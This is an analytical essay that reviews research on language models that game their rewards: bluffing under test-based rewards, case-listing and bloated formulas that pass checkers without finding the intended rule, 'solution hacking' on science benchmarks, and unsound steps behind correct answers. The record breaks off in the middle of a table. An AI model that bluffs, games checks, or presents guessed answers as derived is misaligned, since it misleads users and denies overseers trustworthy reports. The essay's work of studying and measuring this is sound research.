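Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately rewarded unproved claims to imitate code review. Tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it has none, so a model whose reward depends on tests is also rewarded for calling a buggy program correct when the tests miss the bug.

On a problem where the goal doesn't follow, claiming that it does is a bluff that always earns b. An honest attempt earns r only if the list is valid, which happens with some probability p. In a group of n answers with k bluffs, the average reward is (k × b + (n − k) × p × r) / n, and a bluff differs from it by

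(n − k) / n × (b − p × r)

Training should therefore favour bluffing when p × r is less than b, and honesty when it is greater. If a model writes valid lists 77% of the time, r must be at least 1.3 times b before training should favour honesty.

The results matched the prediction well. Bottman and Oblomkov trained models at various values of p × r / b, measuring p before training. They counted a run as collapsed if the final model answered "underivable" on at most 20% of the problems where that was the correct answer. No run with a ratio above 1 collapsed, on Datalog or in similar experiments with code and school maths. On the easier Datalog problems, all three runs with a ratio of 0.80 collapsed.

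Honesty could recover when the ratio started slightly below 1. In all four runs that started at 0.95, the share of honest answers first fell to between 6% and 48%, then rose to between 68% and 85%. Meanwhile, the models had become better at writing valid lists, with p rising from 0.77 to about 0.87, which pushed the ratio above 1. A control experiment rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward, whether or not the list was valid. Getting better at writing valid lists then did not increase the models' reward, and honesty collapsed in all nine control runs with a ratio below 1.

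The models that collapsed on the easier problems still encoded whether a problem was derivable. Bottman and Oblomkov had fitted a simple classifier to the model's internal activity before training. When applied to ten collapsed models, the classifier still ranked a random derivable problem above a random underivable one 92% to 99% of the time. "Bluffing" is therefore a fair description of their behavior.

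Giving no reward for unproved claims was the simplest prevention, and it kept models between 90% and 99.5% honest. Where that isn't possible throughout training, starting that way can help. On harder problems, three runs that rewarded only valid proofs and lists for the first 200 steps stayed at least 67% honest after the researchers switched to a ratio of 0.92 (still using the original p). Three runs that used that ratio from the start dropped to between 4% and 15% honest and recovered only partly. Rewarding the honest answer too much also causes problems. When the ratio was 3 in the code experiments, two models called only about half of the correct programs correct.

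The same comparison may explain why models list trains mainly on hard tasks. Under an extensional check, a listing and a general rule earn the same reward, so b equals r and the ratio is p, the model's chance of finding a rule that works. On basic tasks p is close to 1, and a listing offers almost no advantage. When p is 3%, a listing earns over 30 times as much reward on average. Under the renaming test b is zero, so a listing earns no reward. This explanation extrapolates from Datalog, and a model can learn to prefer listings only if it sometimes tries one.

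### Repairing the checker

The renaming test takes little extra work, since it only requires running the answer a second time. AIML-TUDA's *Isomorphic Perturbation Testing (IPT)*, an online tool for these train tasks, applies it to one rule at a time. Rejecting any answer that contains the name of a train or car would catch the same listings, but renaming also works when an answer uses names less openly, for instance by computing with the number at the end of "train7". Both fixes depend on the designer knowing that names are irrelevant, and neither applies to a task with no arbitrary names, such as writing a program for the squares.

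A checker needs new trains to catch rules that fit by accident. SLR-Bench could easily supply them, because its generator has the hidden rule and can label any number of trains. But the original trains would have to be informative enough to single out that rule, or the checker would penalise reasonable guesses. Batzoglou's benchmark of logical formulas uses held-out examples in this way.

A trusted checker that is too resource-intensive to run all the time may not help much if it runs only occasionally. Gupta and Joshi report that in the arithmetic experiment, using a perfect checker at every tenth step made a permanent stall temporary. Preventing a collapse took a perfect check every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger. Repairing the tests can be more efficient. In another study they describe, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests for a collection of programming tasks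 removed about half of the wrong passes.

Researchers have tried most of these repairs under narrow conditions. Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable errors during training, each on one task or a few models. Of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model.

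## First-order formulas that fit the examples but are too long

Formulas in Batzoglou's benchmark *INDUCTION* can't name objects, so a plain list of cases is impossible and every answer would pass the renaming test. But a model can still miss the intended rule by sorting the examples into cases and describing each case separately, which usually takes a long formula. Compact formulas did far better than long ones on new examples in one of the benchmark's tasks, and slightly better in another.

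### "Some" and "all"

Each problem shows the model several small worlds, most with between 5 and 12 objects. An object can have attribute P or Q, and two objects can stand in relation R or S. The letters mean nothing in the benchmark, but the formulas are easier to read with meanings, so suppose that the objects are people:

- P(x): x is a pilot
- Q(x): x is a doctor
- R(x, y): x emails y
- S(x, y): x phones y

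Some people in each world are labelled. The model must write a single formula that is true of the labelled people and false of everyone else, in every world.

The formulas are in first-order logic, which adds two quantifiers to "and", "or" and "not". "There is a y" means that at least one person in the world fits the description that follows, and "for all y" means that every person does. Suppose S(x, y) means that x phones y, and Q(y) means that y is a doctor. Then "there is a y such that S(x, y) and Q(y)" is true of anyone who phones a doctor, and "for all y, if S(x, y) then Q(y)" is true of anyone who phones only doctors. The second formula is also true of someone who phones nobody, because only a call to a non-doctor would make it false.

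Quantifiers can also be nested. "Everyone x phones also phones a doctor" needs a "there is" for the doctor inside a "for all" for the people x phones. Most of the benchmark's harder problems have an intended rule with two quantifiers nested like this.

### Three tasks

Batzoglou explains the three tasks with a simpler rule, which in the invented meanings is "x is a pilot and emails someone".

In the full-observation task, the model sees every fact about every world. Its formula passes if it gives everyone the right label. This task has 375 problems with four to ten worlds each.

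The contrastive task has 200 problems, each with seven or eight ordinary worlds and two or three contrasting ones. In a contrasting world, the formula must get at least one person wrong. Suppose that every pilot in the ordinary worlds emails someone. The shortcut "x is a pilot" then fits those worlds as well as the intended rule does. A contrasting world can include a pilot who emails nobody and label all the pilots, including that one. The shortcut fails the task because it matches these labels perfectly, while the intended rule gets that pilot wrong, as the task requires.

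The missing-facts task, also with 200 problems, hides a fifth of the facts about who emails whom and, in the easier problems, who phones whom. A formula passes if the hidden facts can be filled in, separately for each world, so that the formula matches all the labels. For example, if the facts don't show whether a labelled pilot emails someone, "x is a pilot and emails someone" passes, because the checker can fill in the email.

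### Removing the easy shortcuts

The generator picks an intended rule from a library of about 200 basic patterns and their variants, then builds random worlds and labels them by the rule. For the full-observation task, it also keeps a pool of about 1,500 rival formulas. Some are simple, such as "x is a doctor", and some are complex. Others are near-copies of intended rules, with a condition missing, an attribute swapped or a relation reversed. Each new world must eliminate at least one rival that fitted all the earlier worlds.

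After that, the generator throws out the whole problem if any of these fits every world:

- a single attribute or relation
- a part of the intended rule on its own
- a combination of attributes and relations without quantifiers

In the contrastive task, the generator deliberately leaves two to four rival formulas that fit the ordinary worlds. It then builds each contrasting world so that at least one rival matches that world's labels and therefore fails.

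These filters work against short formulas but can do little about long ones, because first-order logic can describe a finite world so completely that no differently arranged world fits the description. A long enough formula can therefore identify each example world and describe the labelled people in it without using any names. Models sometimes write rough versions of such formulas. On one contrastive problem with a 16-node reference formula, GPT-5.2 returned a formula of 539 nodes that checks properties of the whole world, such as whether there is exactly one doctor, and applies a different rule depending on the results.

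### Fifteen nodes and seventy

Batzoglou counts variables as nodes too, so an attribute test such as Q(x) has size 2, where the count for the six plants gave it 1. The rule "everyone x phones also phones a doctor" is the reference formula for one of the easy problems. The benchmark's language has no "if", so the formula begins "for all y, either x does not phone y or...":

| Part | Nodes |
|---|---|
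| for all y | 2 |
| or | 1 |
| not | 1 |
| S(x, y) | 3 |
| there is a z | 2 |
| and | 1 |
| S(y, z) | 3 |
| Q(z) | 2 |
| Total | 15 |

GPT-5.4 returned exactly this formula. GPT-5.2 returned one that also fits all the worlds in the problem but has 70 nodes. It requires all of the following:

| Condition | Nodes |
|---|---|
| x does not phone themselves | 4 |
| everyone x phones also phones someone | 12 |
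| someone phones x, or everyone x emails also phones someone | 18 |
| x phones nobody, or emails at least two people, or is a doctor whom nobody phones | 33 |
| three "ands" to join the conditions | 3 |
| Total | 70 |

The condition that everyone x phones also phones someone is close to the intended rule, but it leaves out that the person at the end of the chain must be a doctor. The other conditions seem to happen to make up for this omission in the worlds shown. The formula fails in a small new world where Ann is a doctor and phones Ben, Ben phones Cat, and there are no other calls, emails or doctors.

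| Person | Intended rule | 70-node formula |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | false, because Ben phones nobody who is a doctor | true |
| Ben | false, because Cat phones nobody | false |
| Cat | true, because she phones nobody | true |

Ann meets all the long formula's conditions. She doesn't phone herself, Ben phones someone, she emails nobody, and she is a doctor whom nobody phones.

### Accuracy with a size limit

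Batzoglou reports accuracy in two ways, with no limit on length and with a limit of 25 nodes above the reference formula. These are some of the results, in percent of all problems:

| Model | Full observation, any length | Within limit | Contrastive, any length | Within limit | Missing facts, any length | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 43.7 | 19.5 | 82.5 | 73.0 | 78.0 | 59.5 |
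| GPT-5.4 | 43.5 | 32.0 | 79.0 | 76.0 | 93.5 | 64.0 |
| Grok 4 | 50.7 | 46.7 | 78.0 | 75.5 | 53.0 | 53.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 34.4 | 33.9 | 78.5 | 78.0 | 51.5 | 51.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.7 | 18.9 | 79.5 | 75.5 | 58.0 | 57.0 |

All five models have newer successors, so the scores matter less than the differences between the columns. On full observation, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 do about equally well without the limit, but GPT-5.2 loses more than half of its score when the limit applies. GPT-5.2 had solved 89% of the easy problems and GPT-5.4 71%, but GPT-5.2 solved none of the 50 hardest, while GPT-5.4 solved four.

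The paper reports bloat rates of 24.3% for GPT-5.2 and 11.5% for GPT-5.4 on this task. It defines the rate as a share of correct formulas, but these figures are consistent only with shares of all 375 problems. As shares of correct formulas, the rates are about 56% for GPT-5.2 and 26% for GPT-5.4.

Newer models don't always write more concise formulas. GPT-5.4 wrote fewer bloated formulas than GPT-5.2 on the full-observation and contrastive tasks, but more on the missing-facts task, where they made up 29.5% of its answers. The checker for that task accepts a formula if any way of filling in the missing facts makes it fit the examples, which probably makes it easier for large formulas with many alternatives to pass.

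Batzoglou also tried search programs without a language model. One uses Z3, a program that looks for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. It searches formulas that start with up to two quantifiers and continue with a limited combination of "and", "or" and "not". With 30 minutes per problem, it solved 48.8% of the full-observation problems, 82.0% of the contrastive ones and all of the missing-facts ones. A version built around the most common shapes of the reference formulas solved 65.9% of the full-observation problems, more than any language model, but those shapes gave it a rough guide to the answers. ILASP, a system that learns logical rules from examples, solved 15.7% of the full-observation problems and 45.5% of the contrastive ones, in a restricted form that couldn't express "for all" conditions.

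Many of the problems that language models failed, or solved only with very long formulas, have solutions with at most two quantifiers that a mechanical search can find. The searches limit complexity by design, whereas a language model can keep adding cases until its formula fits the examples.

### Trying the formulas on new worlds

For each full-observation problem, Batzoglou generated five held-out worlds in the same way as random worlds for the problem itself and labelled them by the reference formula. A formula gets credit for a new world only if it labels everyone in it correctly. These are the percentages of new worlds that the formulas got right, counting only formulas that had passed on the original worlds:

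| Model | At most one node above the reference | Longer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 88.7 | 15.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.6 | 24.8 |
| Grok 4 | 97.6 | 41.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 93.6 | 56.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.8 | 20.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.6 | 73.3 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to be an exception, based on only about three passing formulas in the longer group and 15 new worlds in all.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The short group includes exact copies of the reference formula, which automatically get every new world right because the reference supplied the labels. Models may also write long formulas mainly for hard problems, which tend to have larger worlds with more people to misclassify.

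Batzoglou dealt with both by comparing formulas for the same problem. He took the problems that at least two models had solved, left out exact copies of the reference, and compared the remaining formulas on each problem's new worlds. On problems with both a compact and a bloated formula, the compact formulas were correct on 86.9% of the new worlds and the bloated ones on 12.5%. The compact formula did better on 92% of these problems and worse on 3%. This is much stronger evidence than the comparison between groups, because both formulas are tested on the same worlds against the same intended rule.

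When he compared each problem's shortest and longest formulas, whether or not the longest was bloated, the average gap was smaller, at 36 percentage points. In a regression that controlled for differences between models and problems, each extra node was associated with a drop of about 0.6 points, or roughly 16 points for 25 nodes.

Some of the compact formulas may still be equivalent to the reference. Swapping the two sides of an "and", for example, changes the text of a formula but not its meaning, and Batzoglou doesn't mention excluding such rewrites. They would get 100% on the new worlds, just as exact copies do. So the result shows that a compact formula is usually the intended rule or close to it, while a bloated one usually isn't. It is less clear whether length helps in choosing between two wrong formulas.

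Outside a benchmark, users have no reference formula to show how much longer an answer is than it needs to be, but they could ask several models for a formula and keep the shortest one that fits the examples. The comparison within problems suggests that the shortest would usually be a good choice, at least when the examples are as informative as these.

### Short formulas that fit by accident

The reference formula is just the one the generator used, and shorter formulas sometimes fit the same worlds. In one of the simplest problems, the reference has 20 nodes and picks out people who are neither pilots nor doctors and who email a pilot who isn't a doctor. Grok 4 and GPT-5.2 both returned a 13-node formula for people who are neither pilots nor doctors and who phone someone. It fits every world shown, but the intended rule doesn't involve phone calls, so the formula would mislabel someone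 who is neither a pilot nor a doctor, phones a friend and emails nobody.

Accidents like this are the norm in the contrastive task. Formulas at most one node longer than the reference matched only 7% to 17% of the new ordinary worlds, depending on the model, and longer ones matched 1% to 9%. When formulas for the same problem were compared, the shortest matched 6.2% and the longest 3.0%. Shorter formulas do slightly better, but even a short one that fits the examples is very unlikely to be the intended rule.

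The design of the task explains most of this. The generator is designed to leave a few rival formulas that fit the ordinary worlds, and the contrasting worlds rule out few formulas because a formula needs only one mistake in each of them. One problem has an 18-node reference that picks out x if there is a pilot or doctor such that everyone that person phones also phones x. GPT-5.2 passed with "x is a doctor or emails someone", and Grok 4 passed with "x is a pilot or emails someone". Both formulas have eight nodes and bear little relation to the reference.

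This is consistent with the counting argument about small sets of rules, because too many short candidates fit contrastive problems. So the high scores on the task, around 80% for the best models, are weak evidence of how often those models found the rule.

### "All" replaced by "some"

In the missing-facts task, the models solved far fewer problems within the size limit when the intended rule used both "there is" and "for all" than when it used only "there is". GPT-5.2 fell from 93.2% to 25.3%, Gemini 3 Pro from 92.0% to 16.5%, and Grok 4 from 86.4% to 15.2%.

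Batzoglou examined these models' wrong or over-limit formulas in cases where the intended rule contained "for all". Between 70% and 81% of these formulas used only "there is", replacing a condition on everyone x phones or emails with one that a single suitable person could satisfy.

His worked example has the same intended rule as before, that everyone x phones also phones a doctor. GPT-5.2's answer was true of x in any of these cases:

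- x isn't a pilot and phones a doctor.
- x isn't a pilot, and emails both a pilot who is a doctor and a pilot who isn't.
- x is both a pilot and a doctor, emails themselves, and phones someone who isn't a doctor.

This formula has 61 nodes, 46 more than the reference, and it fails even when the hidden facts are filled in as favourably as possible. Each of its three cases requires x to phone or email someone. If x does neither, x satisfies the intended rule, because there is nobody whose calls could violate it, but x satisfies none of the formula's cases.

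The same substitution can also produce a short formula. On another problem, the rule needed a condition on everyone x emails, but DeepSeek V4 Pro returned the eight-node formula "x emails a pilot". The formula failed on all three worlds, so it isn't a shortcut.

The substitution contributes to bloat when a model keeps adding cases until the formula passes. Among the 45 missing-facts problems with the most complicated nested rules, GPT-5.2 passed 42.2%, but only 8.9% with formulas within the length limit. Grok 4 also passed 8.9%, all within the limit. GPT-5.2's higher score therefore came entirely from formulas over the limit.

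The shares of 70% to 81% would be easier to interpret with a baseline. Models may often write "there is" formulas when they fail, whatever the intended rule, because such formulas are easier to check against a list of facts. The drop in accuracy on "for all" rules doesn't depend on such a baseline, though it could be partly due to other features of the harder problems.

### What the prompt asked for

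The models' prompt included the instruction "Prefer simpler formulas; avoid redundant conjuncts and case-splitting", so GPT-5.2's 70-node answer went against an explicit preference. But the prompt also described the goal as separating the labelled people from the others perfectly, and it didn't mention a limit of 25 nodes. A model that can't find a short formula that works may reasonably submit a long one.

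Batzoglou didn't compare different instructions about length. Leaving the instruction out might have led to more bloat, and stating the limit might have led to less. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether a model disregarded brevity or couldn't find a shorter formula. The results on nested rules suggest the model couldn't, since GPT-5.2 wrote long formulas where it rarely found short ones.

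To test a different change in wording, Batzoglou gave the attributes, relations and objects in 30 problems invented names such as "Blorp" and "Wump" and asked two models to solve the problems again. GPT-5.2 solved two more than before and Gemini 3 Pro solved two fewer. The letters don't seem to matter much, though 30 problems are too few to detect a modest effect.

### Exceptions to a default rule

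The link between length and generalisation looks different when there is no single right formula. In *ABD*, Batzoglou (2026) gave eleven models a default rule with exceptions and asked them to write a formula for the exceptions. With the same invented meanings as before, one default rule is "anyone who emails a pilot phones a doctor". Some people in each world break it. The formula must cover all of them, so that the rule holds for everyone else, but should cover as few other people as possible.

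For this default rule, the formula can't mention phone calls or doctors. Otherwise it could pick out people who email a pilot and don't phone a doctor. A formula that called everyone an exception would always be valid, so Batzoglou also counts how many exceptions a formula makes beyond the fewest possible. A solver calculates that minimum by choosing the exceptions person by person in each world, so there might be no single formula that can match it.

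The 600 problems come in three versions. The model either sees all the facts, or has to make the default rule hold for at least one filling of the hidden facts, or has to make it hold for every filling. Each problem has five new worlds for testing. These are the overall results for some of the models:

| Model | Average size of valid formulas | Valid on worlds shown (%) | Valid on new worlds (%) | Extra exceptions per world, shown | Extra exceptions per world, new |
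|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 10.8 | 95.9 | 80.6 | 1.55 | 2.64 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 11.0 | 95.2 | 82.2 | 1.51 | 2.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.7 | 98.8 | 62.2 | 1.05 | 2.24 |
| GPT-5.2 | 22.0 | 92.2 | 61.5 | 1.25 | 2.45 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.9 | 85.2 | 24.8 | 0.42 | 1.37 |

On new worlds, a formula can stay valid but treat more people as exceptions than necessary, or it can miss someone who breaks the default rule and become invalid. Batzoglou finds that extra exceptions are the main problem when all the facts are visible or when the formula has to work for only one filling of the missing facts. Lost validity is the main problem when it must work for every filling. With all facts visible, 87% of Claude Opus 4.6's formulas were valid on the new worlds, but those had 1.34 more extra exceptions per world than before. When formulas had to work for every filling, only 49% were valid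 on the new worlds, and those had just 0.25 more.

The version where one filling is enough doesn't fit this division very well. Claude Opus 4.6's share of valid answers fell from 98% to 51% there, almost as far as in the strictest version, and the formulas that were still valid also needed 0.92 more exceptions per world.

On problems that several models had solved, formulas no longer than the reference were still valid on the new worlds 85% of the time, compared with 28% for longer ones. This resembles the result from *INDUCTION*, but a short formula can stay valid just because it exempts everyone the default rule covers. One of the robust formulas that Batzoglou prints, an eight-node answer from Claude Opus 4.6, makes an exception of anyone who emails a pilot. The default rule is about exactly those people, so it ends up applying to nobody and can't fail in any world.

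Every problem in the benchmark allows an answer like this, because the model may always use the attributes and relations in the "anyone who..." part of the default rule. A model that copied that part each time would score 100% for validity on both the shown and the new worlds without learning anything from them. Two of the three robust formulas that Batzoglou prints are such copies, so the 85% probably includes many others. In this benchmark, even a short formula can be a shortcut, and only the number of exceptions reveals it.

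The copied condition also makes the extra exceptions harder to interpret. Batzoglou reads the increase as a sign that models fitted their formulas too closely to the worlds shown. But Claude Opus 4.6's copied condition doesn't depend on those worlds, and its exceptions still rose from 3.4 to 5 per world. In that problem, the new worlds evidently contained more people who email pilots. The new worlds hadn't gone through the step that adds worlds to defeat simple formulas, so they may differ from the shown worlds in other ways too. Formulas longer than the reference that stayed valid also gained fewer exceptions than shorter ones (0.52 per world against 0.95), which doesn't look like ordinary overfitting either.

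Losing validity on new worlds is better evidence that a formula fitted the examples by accident, and it happens to short formulas too. In one problem, Gemini 3 Pro's 12-node formula made exceptions of people who email a pilot and aren't pilots themselves. It was valid on all eight worlds shown but failed on all five new ones, where some pilots broke the default rule. In another problem, the default rule was that anyone who emails a pilot is a doctor. Claude Opus 4.6's 18-node formula made exceptions of pilots who email at least one person and email only pilots. GPT-5.2's 19-node formula made exceptions of people who email exactly one person, if that person is a pilot. Both formulas made five exceptions in the worlds shown, the fewest possible, but GPT-5.2's failed on one of the new worlds.

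GPT-5.4 did the most to limit exceptions and wrote by far the longest formulas. In the two more lenient versions, 56.8% of its valid formulas made fewer exceptions than the reference, and those formulas averaged 90 nodes. The prompt partly supports this choice, because it ranks validity first, few exceptions second and simplicity third, so adding 50 nodes to avoid one exception follows that order. However, the models were also told in the prompt that their formulas would be tested on new worlds, and only 28.5% of GPT-5.4's valid formulas remained valid there.

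## Science questions and grid puzzles solved by an unintended method

A checker for logical formulas can test the model's rule on new worlds, but the answer to most science questions is a number, a name or a short expression, which the checker only compares with a reference answer. A lucky guess therefore scores as much as a full derivation. To address this, several research groups have also graded the written solution, which requires them to decide which methods to accept.

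### Solution hacking

In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Xuan Ren and colleagues at Alibaba define solution hacking as reaching the correct answer by a shortcut that bypasses the skill a question is meant to test. Three conditions have to hold:

1. The shortcut replaces an essential step. Guessing an incidental value along the way doesn't count.
2. It replaces the skill in question. A method can differ from the reference solution and still use that skill.
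3. The reasoning doesn't establish the answer and shows only that it fits some of the conditions.

Trying out candidates can therefore be legitimate or not. In one chemistry example, a model had to identify a thallium salt that is 81% metal by mass. It recalled thallium sulfate, confirmed that the percentage matched, and stopped without calculating the percentages for thallium carbonate (87%) or thallium nitrate (77%). In a similar question that Ren and colleagues accept as legitimately solved, the model first derived an equation from the measurements, then tried iron and used the equation to exclude the other metals.

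They sort the shortcuts into five kinds and a remainder:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Numerical search | closing in on a value by repeated calculation where the question calls for a derivation |
| Enumeration | trying candidates and stopping at the first that fits |
| Pattern guessing | seeing 1, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9 and guessing multiples of the golden ratio, rounded down |
| Formula guessing | remembering that a certain elastic rope hangs in a parabola, then adding a two-line justification |
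| Answer guessing | remembering thallium sulfate and checking one figure |
| Other | dropping a condition and solving the easier problem |

Formula guessing made up 66% of the flagged solutions in physics, and answer guessing 60% of those in chemistry.

### A judge built from 300 labels

To measure how common this is, Ren and colleagues used human labels to develop an automatic judge. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answer hard questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, some from science olympiads and some from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level questions. They picked 300 of the solutions, including 107 that a first version of the judge had flagged. Experts with doctorates in the field labelled each solution as hacked or clean without seeing the judge's output. The researchers used 180 of the labels to refine the judge and kept 120 for a final test.

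The finished judge is a panel of the same three models, which see the question and the solution but not the reference answer. Two votes out of three are enough to flag a solution. No model judges its own work, so when a panel member wrote the solution, both of the others have to agree. These are the panel's results on the labelled solutions, apart from seven that the counts leave out:

| | Panel flagged it | Panel cleared it |
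|---|---|---|
| Expert: hacked | 63 | 40 |
| Expert: clean | 32 | 158 |

The panel agreed with the experts on 75% of the solutions, whereas a judge that flagged none would have agreed on 65%. A third of the panel's flags were wrong. The share was about the same for the model that looked for lookup tables in sequence programs, before its instructions included examples.

Some of these errors may be differences of opinion. Only one expert labelled each solution, so nobody knows how often two experts would agree, and the experts marked some cases as borderline.

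### The rates

The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to easy textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam. These percentages include solutions with wrong answers, although the definition covers only correct ones. Weak models also answered only the harder sets, so the rates come from different mixes of models. With just the strongest current version from each family, the rates still rise steeply, from 2.2% to 16.1% and 26.3%.

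Flags on correct answers matter more for benchmark scores, since those are the answers that earn credit. Here are some of the eleven models' results on the competition problems and Humanity's Last Exam combined:

| Model | Correct (%) | Share of correct answers flagged (%) | Correct and unflagged (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 48.1 | 21.0 | 38.0 |
| Kimi-K3 | 46.9 | 11.0 | 41.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.0 | 8.2 | 40.4 |
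| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.0 | 21.2 | 33.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.0 | 23.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 19.6 | 19.0 | 15.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1 | 44.1 | 5.7 |

Ren and colleagues write that the flagged share grows steeply as models get weaker. The two weakest models have the highest shares, but GPT-5.2's share is slightly lower than GPT-5.5's, even though GPT-5.2 gave less than half as many correct answers. The 44.1% for GPT-4.1 is based on very few answers, apparently 15 out of 34.

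Newer versions mostly hacked less. The flagged share of all solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% across three versions of GPT, from 5.1 to 5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three versions of Gemini Pro. Claude Opus fell from 50.3% in version 4.5 to 20.4% in 4.7, then rose to 35.2% in 4.8. A single outside model judged each family, and some judges are stricter than others, so the trends within each family are more reliable than the differences between families.

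### Are these lower bounds?

The panel missed 40 hacked solutions and wrongly flagged 32 clean ones, so it flagged slightly fewer than the experts did. Ren and colleagues conclude that all their reported rates are lower bounds. But whether misses outnumber false alarms depends on how common hacking is. If h is the true share of hacked solutions and the panel's error rates stay the same, then:

share flagged = 0.61 × h + 0.17 × (1 − h)

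The panel's reported rate equals the true rate of hacked solutions, h, when h is about 30%. If 50% of a model's solutions were hacked, the panel would flag only 39%. If 10% were hacked, it would flag 21%, about twice the true rate.

The error rates evidently vary. The panel flagged only 2.2% of solutions to easy problems, so its false-alarm rate there must be far below 17%. The labelled sample also included extra solutions that an earlier judge had found suspicious, which probably raised the false-alarm rate. So the formula can't correct the published figures, but it shows that undercounting in the sample as a whole doesn't guarantee undercounting for each model.

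Ren and colleagues have a second argument, based on the first version of the judge. They took the share of flagged solutions that experts confirmed as hacks and the share of cleared solutions in which experts found hacks, and applied both to the full set of solutions from the three labelled models. This raised the estimate for mathematics from 31% to about 37%, for physics from 13% to 22% and for chemistry from 21% to 38%. This is decent evidence that the judge undercounted hacks for these three models on average, but the method doesn't work for other material. Applying the same overall shares to the easy problems would raise the estimate from 2.2% to about 22%, which is hard to believe for textbook exercises that the models nearly always got right.

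The bigger gap is that no expert labelled solutions from the other eight models. Every labelled solution came from a member of the panel, so the error counts apply to a rule that required two votes out of two. For the other eight, two votes out of three were enough. That rule is looser, particularly as GPT-5.2 flagged 46% of a shared sample and the other two judges about 26% each, so it should catch more hacks but also raise more false alarms. The range from 8.2% to 44.1% also depends on the error counts for correct answers, which the researchers did not publish separately. "Lower bound" is a fair guess for the three labelled models together, but the evidence doesn't support it for every model.

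### Six consecutive primes

The judge's accuracy matters less if the definition misidentifies shortcuts. In the main worked example, the model had to find the six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It took the sixth root, about 200,162, tested the odd numbers from 200,130 to 200,200 for primality, and multiplied primes until the product matched. Ren and colleagues say this meets all three of their conditions for a hack.

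The third condition doesn't seem to hold. In a smaller case, the product of three consecutive primes is 4,199. Its cube root is about 16.1, the nearby primes are 11, 13, 17 and 19, and 13 × 17 × 19 = 4,199. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, so no other primes can be the answer. The multiplication is therefore a complete proof, and the same is true for six primes and 32 digits. Remembering thallium sulfate is different because the model didn't examine the rival salts.

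The other two conditions depend on what the question was for. Ren and colleagues refer to an intended number-theoretic derivation but don't say what it is, and it is hard to think of one that involves no search. If the question's author had a particular technique in mind, solving the question by search gives no evidence that the model knows that technique, and a benchmark meant to test such techniques would overrate the model. The standard prompt asked only for step-by-step reasoning and an answer, so it didn't tell the models that any particular technique was expected.

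The paper's opening illustration has a similar problem: a model finds the roots of a quadratic equation by trying numbers instead of using the formula. If it finds two different roots exactly, it has solved the equation, because a quadratic has at most two, but it hasn't derived the exact roots if it finds only decimal approximations.

The researchers therefore apply the term "solution hacking" both to answers with too little support and to well-supported answers reached by an unwanted method. The second group is probably small. Numerical search and enumeration together account for 16% of the flagged solutions in mathematics, 2% in physics and 6% in chemistry, and some of those searches will have been incomplete. These shares are rough because the first version of the judge agreed with the experts on the kind of shortcut less than half the time. Still, most flags concern guessed formulas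 and answers, where the complaint about missing support is more convincing.

### Telling models not to take shortcuts

Ren and colleagues also gave the three panel models four different instructions against shortcuts. Each one allowed the model to reply that it couldn't solve the problem rigorously. In percent of 1,008 attempts at hard questions:

| Instruction | Correct | Correct and unflagged | Declined | Wrong or missing |
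|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 41.5 | 34.7 | 0.0 | 58.5 |
| Derive the answer, but search where search is the intended method | 39.8 | 35.1 | 13.1 | 47.1 |
| Avoid a list of banned shortcuts | 38.3 | 34.8 | 13.2 | 48.5 |
| Prove that the answer is the only one | 37.6 | 34.1 | 16.5 | 45.9 |
| Name the method first, then label each key step as derived or guessed | 33.3 | 31.3 | 22.5 | 44.2 |

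Under the strictest instruction, accuracy fell by 8.2 points. Flagged answers account for 4.8 of these points and unflagged answers for the other 3.4, so the instruction also eliminated a fair number of apparently honest solutions. The mildest instruction eliminated none of them. All four instructions also reduced wrong answers by at least ten points, which may matter more to a user than the lost accuracy.

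The researchers argue that the models could not derive the answers they had reached through shortcuts, because forbidding shortcuts led them to decline to answer rather than solve more problems honestly. But the models were allowed to decline and had been told that a guess counts as failure, so they might have given up on problems they could have solved. On competition mathematics problems, which were more within the models' reach, requiring a proof that the answer was unique raised the share of correct and unflagged answers from 51.9% to 56.2%. This suggests that the models could have solved at least some of those problems without the shortcuts they took.

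### Unsound steps behind correct answers

Checking for wrong steps is different from checking for unintended methods, because a model can make an invalid step while attempting a proper derivation, or use an unintended method such as search without making a mistake. When Ren and colleagues tried a checker that looks only for wrong steps, it flagged 85% of the hacked solutions with correct answers, but also 53% of the clean ones.

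*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* focuses on glaring errors. Iván Arcuschin and colleagues gave six models 215 problems from the Putnam, a difficult undergraduate mathematics competition, leaving out problems with easily guessed answers. They kept the solutions with correct answers and used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to check each step against eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the step was obviously invalid, whether the final answer depended on it, and whether the mistake was later acknowledged in the solution. One of the researchers then reviewed every flagged solution.

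One problem is to find every positive whole number n for which 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers. Only n = 1 works. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of values for n = 2, found that it failed, and claimed that "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every n from 2 upwards. A proof for n = 2 takes a few lines. Squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, so a and c must be multiples of 3, and then b must be one too. Dividing all three by 3 gives a smaller solution, and positive whole numbers can't keep getting smaller forever. Larger n needs a similar argument with even numbers.

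In another case, the same model summed the infinite series 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + … to −2, using a formula that works only when the terms shrink, and still reached the correct final answer of 17/21.

The counts depend heavily on who does the judging:

| Model | Correct answers | Unsound step, confirmed by hand | Flagged by a newer judge |
|---|---|---|---|
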